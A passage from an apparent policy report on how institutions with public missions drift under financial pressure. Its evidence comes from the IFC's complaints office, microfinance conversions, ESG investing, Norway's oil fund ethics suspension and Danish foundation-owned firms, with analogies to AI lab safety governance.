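CAO's wider record is similar to the notorious Mundra and Bridge cases. An external review in 2020 found that the IFC and MIGA had taken satisfactory action to remedy violations and the resulting harm in only 13 percent of the projects that CAO was monitoring, as quoted in Bretton Woods Project's *IFC and MIGA must walk the accountability walk* (2020). CAO did better as a mediator, with about 75 percent of its dispute resolution cases ending in full or partial agreement, according to the Green Climate Fund's Independent Redress Mechanism's *Lessons learnt through the external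 review*. The mediated cases may have been easier, though, because both sides have to be willing to talk.

The IFC's action plans adopted 88 percent of CAO's recommendations in the year to June 2025, according to CAO (2025). The Bridge case shows that much can still go wrong after the IFC adopts a recommendation and before it helps anyone.

CAO changed some of the IFC's procedures. After the Bridge case, the IFC added child protection to its risk screening and investment contracts, and reviewed its whole portfolio for similar dangers. In July 2024 it announced a new approach to leaving investments responsibly (IFC 2024). This was overdue, because the IFC has much less influence over a company once the company repays its loan or the IFC sells its shares. At Mundra, the client ended the IFC's involvement by repaying its loan early.

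CAO's investigations also made public how many incidents at Bridge schools the IFC knew about, which outsiders might otherwise never have learned. But the IFC's board, not CAO, decides whether to act on the findings, and that board is also responsible for the IFC's finances.

In mid-2026 the board rejected CAO's finding that the IFC broke its own rules when it invested in Cambodian microfinance lenders, whose borrowers reported losing land and going hungry. The board's decision freed the IFC from having to draw up an action plan, according to the Bank Information Center's *BIC's Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability*. CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned in response, according to Both ENDS's *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending*. Both groups campaign on behalf of borrowers, and CAO may have been wrong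 about Cambodia. But CAO offers little protection when the board has most to lose, because CAO's findings stand only if the board agrees with them.

The board also decided in June 2026 to merge CAO with the World Bank's other complaints bodies. The World Bank (2026) promises that the new office will be independent of management and report directly to the boards, and that the merger won't affect existing cases. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the campaign group Urgewald points out that the boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new office's rules. He regards the choice of its head as the first test. More than 50 civil society groups have asked to take part in that choice, and CAO's policy has long required such participation.

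### Microfinance lenders that became banks

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later became companies, often to accept savings deposits and borrow more to lend. Researchers have followed hundreds of these lenders, so microfinance is the best-measured case of conversion. Its data on whom the institutions serve are better than those in the hospital studies.

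A lender has a financial reason to prefer richer customers, who tend to take larger loans. If it costs $25 to check a borrower and collect the payments, the lender must charge 25 percent to cover that cost on a $100 loan, but only 2.5 percent on a $1,000 loan.

In *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch studied 124 lenders in 49 countries. They found that lenders could serve poor people and make a profit, though serving the very poorest was harder. Among lenders that dealt with individuals instead of groups, the financially self-sufficient ones made smaller loans and lent more to women. But larger lenders made larger loans and lent less to women. The researchers did not call this mission drift in the strict sense, because the change went with growth rather than the pursuit of profit.

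In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm used eleven years of rating agency reports to look for drift. They found that the industry's average loan had not grown and that lenders had not moved toward cities. However, both higher profits and higher costs tended to go with larger loans. They concluded that lenders should concentrate on cutting costs. Making a $100 loan more cheaply weakens the conflict between profit and mission.

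Rated lenders chose to let outsiders inspect them, so they may have been better run than unrated lenders. Lenders that collapsed or never sought a rating could have drifted without affecting the average.

The most direct evidence on conversion comes from *From NGOs to Banks* (2017), in which Bert D'Espallier and colleagues compared lenders before and after they became shareholder-owned companies. After conversion, lenders' costs and interest rates fell, but their average loan grew. Borrowers who could still get a loan were probably better off, but the effect on people who wanted only a very small loan is less clear. Lenders also choose when to convert, and one that was already growing quickly might have moved to larger loans anyway.

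### The Compartamos share sale

Compartamos started as a Mexican charity in 1990 and later became a bank. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30 percent of its shares to the public for roughly $450 million. All of the money went to the sellers, not the bank. Borrowers, mostly poor women, were paying interest of around 100 percent a year, including tax.

Richard Rosenberg examined the sale that year in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering*, written for CGAP, a microfinance research group based at the World Bank. The original investors had put in about $6 million, and their shares were now worth about $1.5 billion, equivalent to doubling their money every year for eight years.

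Before the share sale, the founding charity, the American nonprofit Accion and the IFC owned about two-thirds of Compartamos and could have voted for lower interest rates. Defenders of high rates argued that profits let the bank grow and reach more poor people, and that a successful sale would attract private money to microfinance. Both arguments are reasonable, and Compartamos did grow very quickly. But nonprofit owners also gain when a company charges its customers more, and they can always find a good use for the money.

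A later experiment tested how much profit Compartamos would have lost by charging less. In *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (2019), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman randomly varied the interest rates that the bank offered across 80 regions. By the third year, a rate 10 percent lower led people to borrow about 29 percent more, and the bank's profits did not change. Over this range, lower rates therefore did not conflict with the owners' returns, but no one knew this before the experiment because lower rates had not been tried.

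### Why loan size is a disputed measure

Most of these studies treat a rising average loan size as a sign that a lender is abandoning the poor. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz object in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011) that the average can rise for other reasons. Poor customers may borrow more once they have repaid a first loan, and a lender may take on richer customers to help pay for lending to poor ones.

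Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor borrowers with loans of $200 each. Its average loan could rise to $360 in three ways:

| What changes | Poor borrowers | Better-off borrowers | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every borrower repays and takes a $360 loan | 1,000 | 0 | $360 |
| The lender adds 250 shopkeepers who borrow $1,000 each | 1,000 | 250 | $360 |
| The lender replaces 200 poor borrowers with shopkeepers who borrow $1,000 each | 800 | 200 | $360 |

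Only the lender that replaced its poor borrowers has clearly drifted, but a researcher can't identify it from the average alone. The number of poor borrowers would identify it in this case, though few lenders regularly measure their customers' incomes.

Loan size can also fail to reveal drift. Compartamos still made small loans when its interest rates were near 100 percent. In Cambodia, critics said lenders had lent poor people too much, so a lender that reached more of them could have done more harm. Judging an AI lab by the number of safety tests it runs has the same problem, because the number could rise while the tests became less likely to stop a release.

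### How far poverty goals resemble safety goals

Development banks and institutions with a safety mandate are both supposed to help or protect people who have little power over them. The fishing families at Mundra, for example, weren't the IFC's customers, so they had no business to take elsewhere. Staff in both kinds of institution can also point to output, such as loans or new models, long before anyone knows whether it did harm.

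Public goals can also conflict with each other. The Mundra plant brought electricity to five Indian states, and its defenders could sincerely believe that the power mattered more than the fishing grounds. An AI lab could make a similar argument for releasing a model that speeds up medical research.

Poverty goals should be easier to keep than safety goals, because failures are common enough to learn from. The slow response at Mundra and Bridge is therefore more worrying for anyone relying on a similar office to enforce a safety mandate.

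A complaints office also usually depends on someone complaining, and people tend to do so after they have been harmed. CAO completed the Mundra audit when the plant was already running, and it learned of the abuse at Bridge schools only because it was in Nairobi for another reason. After a catastrophe, such an office could do little more than assign blame. To prevent one, it would have to hear from people inside the company before a release and be able to delay the release while it investigated. CAO has never had comparable power over the IFC's investments.

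## Portfolio, voting and survey data on pension and sovereign funds

The IFC negotiates with every company it finances and can write conditions into the contract. A pension fund usually buys its shares on the stock exchange and holds small, non-controlling stakes in thousands of companies. If it has an environmental, social and governance (ESG) mandate, the mandate seldom states how much return the fund may give up for those goals.

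A fund can refuse to hold a company's shares (exclusion), or it can keep them and vote against the managers or press them in private (engagement). A fund that excludes a company misses the gains if the shares do well, while the company loses very little, because another investor buys them. Funds that want to look responsible without giving up returns will therefore prefer voting and engagement, but so will funds that think they can change a company more by remaining shareholders.

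### How much return institutions give up

Some institutions knowingly accept lower returns. In *Impact investing* (2021), Barber, Morse and Yasuda examined about 24,000 investments that some 3,500 investors made in venture capital and similar funds between 1995 and 2014. Of the 4,659 funds, 159 were impact funds, which state a social goal alongside a financial one. Their annual returns were 4.7 percentage points lower than those of comparable ordinary funds.

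That gap alone doesn't show that investors chose to earn less, because they may have expected impact funds to do just as well. Barber and colleagues therefore estimated the return investors could have expected from each fund when it was raising money, using only information available then. In their model, the coefficient on the impact label was 0.591 and the coefficient on expected return was 3.354. The ratio of the two is 0.18, or 18 percentile ranks of expected return. The average investor was as willing to choose an impact fund at the 41st percentile as an ordinary fund at the 59th.

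Eighteen ranks equal about 3.7 percentage points of return a year, or 2.5 points under a different way of forecasting returns. On $100 million invested for ten years, earning 8.3 percent a year instead of 12 percent means ending up with about $89 million less. Investors with experience of impact funds were especially likely to choose another, which is hard to explain if the returns had simply disappointed them.

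| Investor | Percentile ranks given up, same forecast for everyone | Percentile ranks given up, forecast by type of investor |
|---|---|---|
| Development organizations | 27 | 16 |
| Banks and insurers | 23 | 15 |
| Public pension funds | 22 | 18 |
| Foundations | No clear effect | 6 |
| Private pension funds, endowments, corporations and asset managers | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Foundations don't come near the top of this list, even though they exist to serve a mission. Part of the reason may be legal. American foundations face stricter rules on investing for nonfinancial reasons than foundations elsewhere, and Barber and colleagues found that investors under such rules gave up less return. The result is a little discouraging for anyone who relies on the OpenAI Foundation to accept a loss on its shares, although choosing a venture fund is very different from halting a release.

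Public pension funds gave up more return, but not necessarily out of concern for strangers. Barber and colleagues point to political pressure and American state funds' known preference for investing at home. A fund that accepts a lower return to create jobs in its own state is serving voters who can reward its board, unlike people who might die in a catastrophe on another continent. Impact funds were only about 3 percent of the funds on offer, so an institution could invest in one without putting much of its total return at risk.

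### Whether signatories keep their promise

An investor gives up less by signing a pledge than by buying an impact fund. The Principles for Responsible Investment, which large investors founded in 2006 with United Nations support, had nearly 4,000 signatories by the end of 2021, who together managed more than $120 trillion. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) matched investors' shareholdings with the ESG ratings that three data companies gave each stock.

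Outside the United States, signatories' portfolios scored 13 percent of a standard deviation higher than those of other investors. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical investor from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Their scores also rose after they signed. American signatories scored no higher than American investors who had not signed. American signatories that reported no use of ESG information scored 26 percent of a standard deviation lower, which would put a typical one at about the 40th percentile.

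Gibson Brandon and colleagues tested whether American signatories held badly rated companies in order to improve them, and found no sign that the companies' scores rose afterwards. American investors were more likely to sign when they had recently performed poorly, and they attracted more money after signing, so signing seems to have been partly a form of advertising.

The law may also matter. In 2013 the UK Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, clarified that investors could consider ESG factors without breaching their duties to clients. British signatories' scores then rose relative to those of other British investors. This was one legal change in one country, and something else may have happened at the same time. But it fits with Barber and colleagues' finding on restrictive laws and suggests that permission to weigh a public goal has some effect, at least on investors who already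 wanted to pursue it. Directors of a public benefit corporation have that permission. The American signatories show that a commitment can change little when nobody enforces it.

ESG ratings are also a crude measure of a public goal because they combine dozens of factors, including board governance. An AI company with low emissions and good disclosure could score well even if it had stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities.

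### What managers and savers say they would accept

Portfolios show what a fund bought but not why, so *Sustainable Investing in Practice* (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 2026) surveyed 509 people who choose shares for investment funds, 219 of them at funds marketed as sustainable. Only 27 percent would let a company sacrifice even one basis point of annual return for better environmental or social performance. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or $1 million a year on a $10 billion portfolio. At the sustainable funds, 30 percent would accept that sacrifice, barely higher than the 24 percent at ordinary funds.

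Managers on both sides said their duty to clients forbade it. Their voting was consistent with this answer. Seventy-eight percent had supported a shareholder proposal they thought would not affect the company's value, but only 27 percent had supported one they thought would lower it slightly.

The same managers often gave up returns when a rule required it. Seventy-two percent had changed decisions because of fund mandates, company policies, clients' wishes or concern for a fund's reputation. Most often, they had to avoid shares they wanted to buy. Depending on the constraint, between 30 and 55 percent of all the managers said their returns had suffered. So a manager who won't trade a dollar of return for any amount of public benefit may still obey a rule that costs far more. I take this as some support for safety-first rules over balancing rules, because a rule that requires managers to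 weigh two goals depends on a willingness to trade returns for public benefit, which most of these managers say they don't have.

Rules can also backfire. Some managers said theirs had stopped them from buying badly behaved companies that they could have improved. Managers may also not give their real motives in a survey. One who privately cares about the climate may find it safer to cite duty, since clients can sue over lost returns.

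The people whose money is invested seem more willing. *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (Bauer, Ruof and colleagues, 2021) surveyed members of a Dutch pension fund that had promised to act on their votes. They voted on whether the fund should press companies on four of the United Nations' development goals instead of three. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, under the same title, reports that 67.9 percent voted for this and 10.8 percent against. Support held up even among members who expected lower returns. The fund's own summary, *Get Real! Your Pension Fund Participants Want to Invest More Sustainably* (Upperman, Groot and colleagues), reports that the supporters were neither confused nor short of information.

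The vote was real, but its cost to the members is unclear. A fund of €20.8 billion may need only a few extra staff to press companies on one more goal. Smeets, Bauer and colleagues (2025) registered a harder test, in which members cast a binding vote on whether to multiply impact investments by five. A large majority for the increase would be much better evidence that savers accept a loss.

Even so, the gap between two-thirds of savers and about a quarter of managers is wide. Hart and Zingales's amoral drift would produce such a gap. Its size means little, though, because the two surveys used different questions and covered different countries.

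Savers who want their money to do good may not care how much good it does. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb and colleagues (2023) offered experienced private investors a choice between an ordinary fund and a sustainable one, and varied how much carbon the sustainable fund saved. The investors would pay a substantial amount for the sustainable fund, but not significantly more when it saved ten times as much carbon. Dedicated impact investors behaved the same way. Both groups seemed to be paying for the good feeling of having chosen responsibly. If shareholders treat AI safety like this, a lab that removed a tenth of its catastrophic risk could win as much shareholder approval as one that removed nearly all of it.

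### Tobacco and guns in California

The conflict over tobacco shares at CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, is one of the few public cases in which a fund's board made a choice after being told the cost. CalPERS decided in 2000 to stop holding the shares. The tobacco industry faced such large lawsuits at the time that board members could defend the decision as prudent as well as ethical. The shares then did very well, and the fund's consultants estimated that by the end of 2014 the ban had cost about $3 billion, roughly 1 percent of the $300 billion that CalPERS managed.

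In 2016 CalPERS staff recommended lifting the fund's ban on tobacco investments. The fund had only about two-thirds of the money it needed for the pensions it had promised, so it had a strong reason to seek higher returns. That December the board's investment committee voted 9 to 3 to keep the ban and extended it to about $550 million of tobacco holdings run by outside managers.

The cost of the 2016 vote was the future return the fund would give up by keeping the ban, which nobody knew. The $3 billion was already lost whichever way the board voted. Tobacco shares fell sharply in 2018, but at the time of the vote the board had good reason to think the ban was expensive. The staff, whose job is to earn returns, wanted to drop it, and the board, which includes state officials and representatives of the members, kept it. The political pressure that Barber and colleagues describe can evidently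 protect a public goal as well as distort it.

CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, found it hard to act on its principles after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut on December 14, 2012. His rifle was made by a company owned by the private equity firm Cerberus. CalSTRS had put about $750 million into Cerberus funds, but only a small part of that money was in the gun maker. CalSTRS announced a review of the investment, and on December 18 Cerberus said it would sell the company.

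No buyer offered a price that Cerberus would accept. In April 2013 the CalSTRS board voted to sell the gun shares it owned directly, worth a few million dollars, but it was up to Cerberus whether to sell the rifle maker. CalSTRS still owned part of the rifle maker indirectly until 2015, when Cerberus offered its investors a way to exit the investment.

Giving up the gun maker would have cost CalSTRS very little, so this was a weak test of its willingness to lose money. It was a better test of how much influence a fund has when it holds cash-flow rights but no control rights. Within four days, CalSTRS was able to embarrass the owner into promising a sale, but it couldn't complete the sale or change what the company made. A pension fund that owns part of an AI lab through a venture capital fund is in much the same position.

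### Norway suspends its exclusions

Norway saves its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, the model for a proposed American fund. Norges Bank, the country's central bank, manages the fund, which was worth about $2.1 trillion in late 2025. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), parliament had unanimously affirmed that the fund had two equally important ethical objectives: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms.

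An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended what to do about them, and Norges Bank decided. Both had to publish their reasons. According to *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice in that period. It put another 23 under observation and chose to talk to ten more. It also excluded 65 coal companies without the council's involvement.

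These records allow a rough check for drift by the managers. The bank chose something milder than the council advised in 17 of the 121 cases, or about one in seven. In seven of these it put the company under observation when the council had recommended exclusion, and in the other ten it opened talks when the council had recommended exclusion or observation. Some of those choices may have been right, since talking to a company can work. A bank that was quietly putting returns first would probably have softened far more of the council's recommendations.

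But most of these decisions cost the fund little, because it holds thousands of companies and dropping one barely changes its return. In August 2025 it sold its stake in Caterpillar, worth about $2 billion, or a tenth of a percent of the fund, because Israeli authorities had used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*.

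Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, said in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) that the council planned to look next at technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, over their work for the Israeli government. He feared that the Caterpillar case had set a "template" that could force the fund to sell some of its most profitable shares. According to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), the technology holdings at risk were worth up to $230 billion, or 11 percent of the fund.

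European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reports that parliament voted 85 to 17 on November 4, 2025, to suspend the exclusions. The governing Labour Party proposed the suspension that day, without the usual committee stage or a hearing, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear-weapons group ICAN Norge. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) notes that Labour voted against its own parliamentary allies. IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that parliament told the government to keep the fund broadly diversified and to seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk.

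If Norway's fund had sold $230 billion of technology shares, it would have received the money and bought something else, so the sale would not have cost Norway $230 billion. If the technology shares had then earned two percentage points a year more than their replacements, the loss would have been $4.6 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of the fund. If they had earned less, Norway would have gained. The fund would also have been less diversified and would have paid for a very large volume of trading.

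Retaliation was a separate worry. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, Devdiscourse's report of a February 2026 speech by the governor of Norges Bank. Part of the pressure therefore came from a foreign government rather than the market. An AI lab could face similar pressure if a government that buys its models objects to its safety rules.

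The interim rules left the bank free to talk to companies, vote its shares and sell within its ordinary investment mandate, but stopped it from excluding companies or putting them under observation for ethical reasons. The council still investigates, but it now sends its findings on problem companies to the bank without publishing them. Outsiders trying to judge the fund can no longer compare what the council found with what the bank did about it.

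### What Norway decided in 2026

Norway was still using interim rules when a government committee delivered its advisory proposals on October 15, 2026, and those rules apply until a new framework replaces them. The committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, had worked since the previous November, according to Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would make its own proposal after a consultation, as Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports.

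NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the committee wants Norges Bank, as a general rule, to try to influence a company before excluding it. The council would still assess how serious a company's conduct was but would no longer recommend what action to take. Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that financial considerations could outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The committee argues that extensive exclusions could limit the fund's choices and weaken its long-term returns. The committee would leave the coal and climate criteria unchanged.

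There is a decent case for trying influence first. Microsoft would hardly notice if Norway sold its shares, but it might listen to a large owner that kept them. The weakness is that Norges Bank would decide. Its returns are public and easy to compare with an index, while the harm prevented by talking to a company is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will shift toward the task that is easier to measure. The bank also made the final decision under the old rules and mostly followed the council, but the council's recommendations were published, so anyone could see when the bank departed from them. The committee would keep the list of excluded companies and the reasons public. If the bank publishes nothing about the companies it decides to keep, outsiders will find it hardest to check the most important decisions.

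The committee also proposes letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France. This provoked the loudest protests, including from Labour's own youth leader. Stoltenberg argues that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons for its defense while refusing to own shares in the companies that make them. This is a different kind of change because his argument is mostly about what the public goal should be, not about giving up the goal for money.

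### A new mandate or a drifting manager

When a manager ignores a rule that is still in force, the remedy is supervision. Norway's managers did not do this on any large scale, at least in the cases the council recorded. Instead, Parliament changed the rule, which it was entitled to do because it had set both objectives on behalf of the fund's owners. The public vote also left a record of who wanted the change and why, which does not happen when a committee gradually shortens its tests.

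The result for outsiders may still be the same. A family in the West Bank has no vote in Norway, and in November 2025 it lost whatever protection the exclusions had offered. A pause isn't yet mission drift, but if the final framework lets returns outweigh ethics where the sums are large, lawmakers will have made a lasting shift. There are already signs that priorities are changing. Parliament once called the two objectives equally important, but the central bank governor said in February 2026 that the fund's primary goal was still to seek high returns.

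The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* objects that a large enough company is now "effectively shielded from divestment, regardless of its conduct." That seems broadly right, although Norges Bank may still sell for other reasons. Defenders reply that the fund pays for pensions, schools and hospitals, and that a rule written when the fund was smaller and the world calmer shouldn't decide whether it owns the world's largest companies. The government's white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), says the framework must fit "the conditions under which the Fund operates."

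The rule worked for 88 companies while the cost was small, but parliament suspended it within a day of the proposal once 11 percent of the fund was at risk. Both sides might agree that the council's record alone would have made an observer in 2024 far too confident that the rule would hold. Delaying a minor product for safety reasons gives equally little evidence of what an AI lab would do with its most valuable model.

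CalPERS is the counterexample, since its board kept the tobacco ban after hearing how much it had cost. But tobacco was a small part of the market, and the ban had already been in place for 16 years. It is easier to keep a rule that costs about 1 percent of a fund over more than a decade than to apply a rule for the first time to a tenth of the fund.

### How funds vote on AI

Funds that will not sell their technology shares can still vote on shareholder proposals. Most proposals about AI ask for a report or more board oversight. In February 2024 an American union federation asked Apple to disclose how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. Norway's fund and the British investor Legal & General backed the proposal, which won about 37 percent of the vote.

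Norway's fund could still vote against company management after parliament suspended its exclusions, and it continued to do so. In December 2025 it supported a proposal that Microsoft report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. Microsoft had advised shareholders to vote against the proposal, which failed and which concerned human rights rather than catastrophic risk from AI.

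The largest American fund managers are much less likely to support such requests. BlackRock backed only about 2 percent of the environmental and social proposals it voted on in the year to June 2025. That figure covers every industry, and BlackRock says many of the proposals are poorly designed or duplicate what companies already do. Still, counting on such managers to press an AI lab would be unwise.

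Vote totals at some technology companies can understate other shareholders' support for a proposal, because founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta. If he opposes a proposal and half of the other votes support it, the published result is about 19.5 percent in favor, which looks like a heavy defeat. If all the other votes supported it, the result would still be only about 39 percent. Buyers of Anthropic's listed shares have the same problem.

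A vote for a report is also a poor test of whether a fund would accept a loss. The report might cost a company a few hundred thousand dollars, while the eight-week delay described in the first section would cost $2 billion. A fund that owned 1 percent of the lab would bear $20 million of that. No fund has faced a proposal of that kind, with so clear a cost, at an AI lab.

A very large fund that owns part of every listed company, known as a universal owner, might have a selfish reason to vote for the delay. Suppose the fund owns 1 percent of each listed company and 1 percent of the lab, and the delay would remove a 0.5 percent risk of $1 trillion in harm. If all of that harm fell on listed companies, the delay would save the fund an expected $50 million and cost it $20 million. The fund would gain as long as more than 40 percent of the harm fell on listed companies. In Edmans and colleagues'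 survey, however, the effect on the investor's other companies was the least important reason for supporting a proposal, so few managers seem to vote with this calculation in mind.

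## Ownership records of companies controlled by nonprofits

A foundation that holds most of a company's votes can dismiss its board, while a pension fund that dislikes the company's conduct can vote its small stake or sell it. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewery since 1882.

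### How a foundation owns a company

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit whose main asset is a controlling stake in a business. A founder usually gives it the shares late in life, and under Danish law can't take them back. The foundation has no owners. Its directors normally choose their own successors. They earn a fixed fee, which averaged about $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's data. Outside investors can own part of the company, and the foundation can keep control with less than half of the equity if its shares carry extra votes. In Denmark, a regulator checks that the foundation obeys the law and its charter, but can't overrule its business decisions.

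Foundations that own companies often have charters that put the company ahead of charity. The foundation that owns the paint maker Hempel must first secure the company's future, and supports cultural, scientific and humanitarian causes "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled." Even so, Danish industrial foundations allocated 18.1 billion kroner, or about $2.6 billion, to charitable purposes in 2023, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*.

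Foundations that control companies are rare in the United States, where heavy taxes since 1969 have discouraged private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of a company. The tax rule has exceptions, and nonprofits that aren't private foundations face few limits on what they can own.

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, distinguishes two reasons a nonprofit may want control of a company. The first is to fund its mission from the profits, as the Carlsberg Foundation does by owning a brewery and spending the proceeds on science. The second is to control how the company operates, as when a charity owns a fair-trade importer so that the importer treats farmers well. Drift in the first case means the profits never reach the scientists, and in the second it means the importer starts treating farmers badly. Eldar and Ørberg think the second kind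 of drift is the greater danger when outside investors supply the capital. They place OpenAI in the second category before its 2025 restructuring and say the restructuring seems to have moved it toward the first. Most of the statistical evidence comes from companies in the first category.

### Survival, debt and returns

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 other companies between 2003 and 2012. The study excluded financial firms.

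| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Companies alive at age 30 that were gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Score for long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The 40-year figure makes foundation ownership look better than it should. A founder might typically hand over a company some 30 years after starting it, so a company that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The comparison between ages 30 and 60 mostly avoids this problem, and the gap is still wide, with about 1 percent of foundation-owned companies disappearing each year, compared with 5 percent of the others. But these disappearances include takeovers, which a foundation can refuse. Thomsen and colleagues also found no significant difference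 between foundation-owned and family-owned companies in how often they closed or were sold, so survival may depend more on having a committed owner than on having a nonprofit one.

Foundation-owned companies carried less debt than other companies, even after adjustment for size, industry and profits. This could help with safety, because a company with little debt is less likely to run short of cash, and Rose found that small airlines had more accidents after years of low profits.

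The difference in long-term behavior between foundation-owned and other companies is tiny, and among large companies the foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part of the index. Foundation-owned companies generally lost fewer managers each year, but they reacted more strongly to a financial loss than other companies, except among large firms.

Thomsen and colleagues did not study returns, but earlier comparisons summarized by Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned Danish companies earned about the same return on equity as other companies, with steadier profits. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable Danish companies that have no foundation, which removes them from the comparison and makes foundation-owned companies look better. Outside Denmark, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied listed companies in more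 than 40 countries and found that foundation-owned ones did at least as well as similar companies. Industrial foundations helped fund this research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), a correction to the 2018 study, disclosed grants from nine of them, including Novo Nordisk's foundation.

These results are evidence against the theory that a company without profit-seeking owners must be badly run, but they are not evidence that foundations give up profit to protect the public. An owner who regularly did so would probably earn a little less, unless better management made up the difference.

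ESG scores come closest to measuring public benefit. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), also by Schröder and Thomsen, reports that foundation-owned companies score higher, especially on environmental and social matters, and kept up these activities during the financial crisis. In *Response*, Eldar and Ørberg give average scores of about 57 for foundation-owned companies and 47 for the others, and note that global leaders score above 75. They suspect that well-run companies with long horizons behave responsibly because it is prudent, but neither side's argument is of much use for judging safety.

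### Managerial distance

Some foundations are barely separate from the companies they own. In 39 percent of the cases Hansmann and Thomsen studied, the same people sat on both boards. Other foundations have their own directors and offices and see the company much as an outside investor would. Hansmann and Thomsen's earlier paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, calls this separation "managerial distance."

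The 2018 version measures a similar idea with an index covering 110 Danish companies. A foundation gets one point for each of these features:

- No more than two of its directors also sit on the company's board.
- Private outside investors own part of the company.
- The company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- Its office has a different address from the company's.
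- Its charter states a general charitable purpose.

The maximum separation score is five, because the outside shares can't be both privately held and listed. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 5 percent, as well as faster sales growth and 1.6 times the odds that the company would replace its chief executive in a given year. The link with replacement was stronger when profits were poor. Returns were highest where the foundation shared a few directors with the company, not where the two were completely separate, perhaps because those directors kept the foundation informed.

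Profitable companies may find it easier to list their shares or pay for a second office. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with older data and found that a foundation's score in 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later. That supports their view that structure affects profit. But the scores hardly changed during the study, so the result comes from comparing different companies, and the link disappears in an analysis of only the changes within each company.

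Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance from the company helps a foundation's directors judge it objectively, and perhaps makes them feel like heirs to its founder. If they are right, a more independent foundation will watch profits more closely. It might also watch safety more closely, but only if its directors get equally clear information about safety. The study measured no safety outcome, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

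The worst failures were at banks, which both Danish studies exclude. A 1988 law let savings associations become companies controlled by foundations. Seventeen did, and only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed foundation directors for poor supervision. The law had required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well, so they were largely supervising themselves. Denmark dropped that rule in 2011.

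Nonprofit control did not keep some of these banks from taking risks that later ruined them, though the group is small and some of the banks that disappeared may have been healthy when they merged. Banks are a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk than a brewery is, because a bank can look profitable for years while taking such risks.

### The Hershey sale that an attorney general stopped

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a trust for a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust held about 31 percent of the company's shares and 77 percent of the votes. Because more than half of the trust's money was in the company, the trustees decided to look for a buyer to spread the risk. When the news broke in July, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

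People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested because they feared a buyer would cut jobs. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale and won a temporary order in September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley. Hershey's shares fell back to $65.

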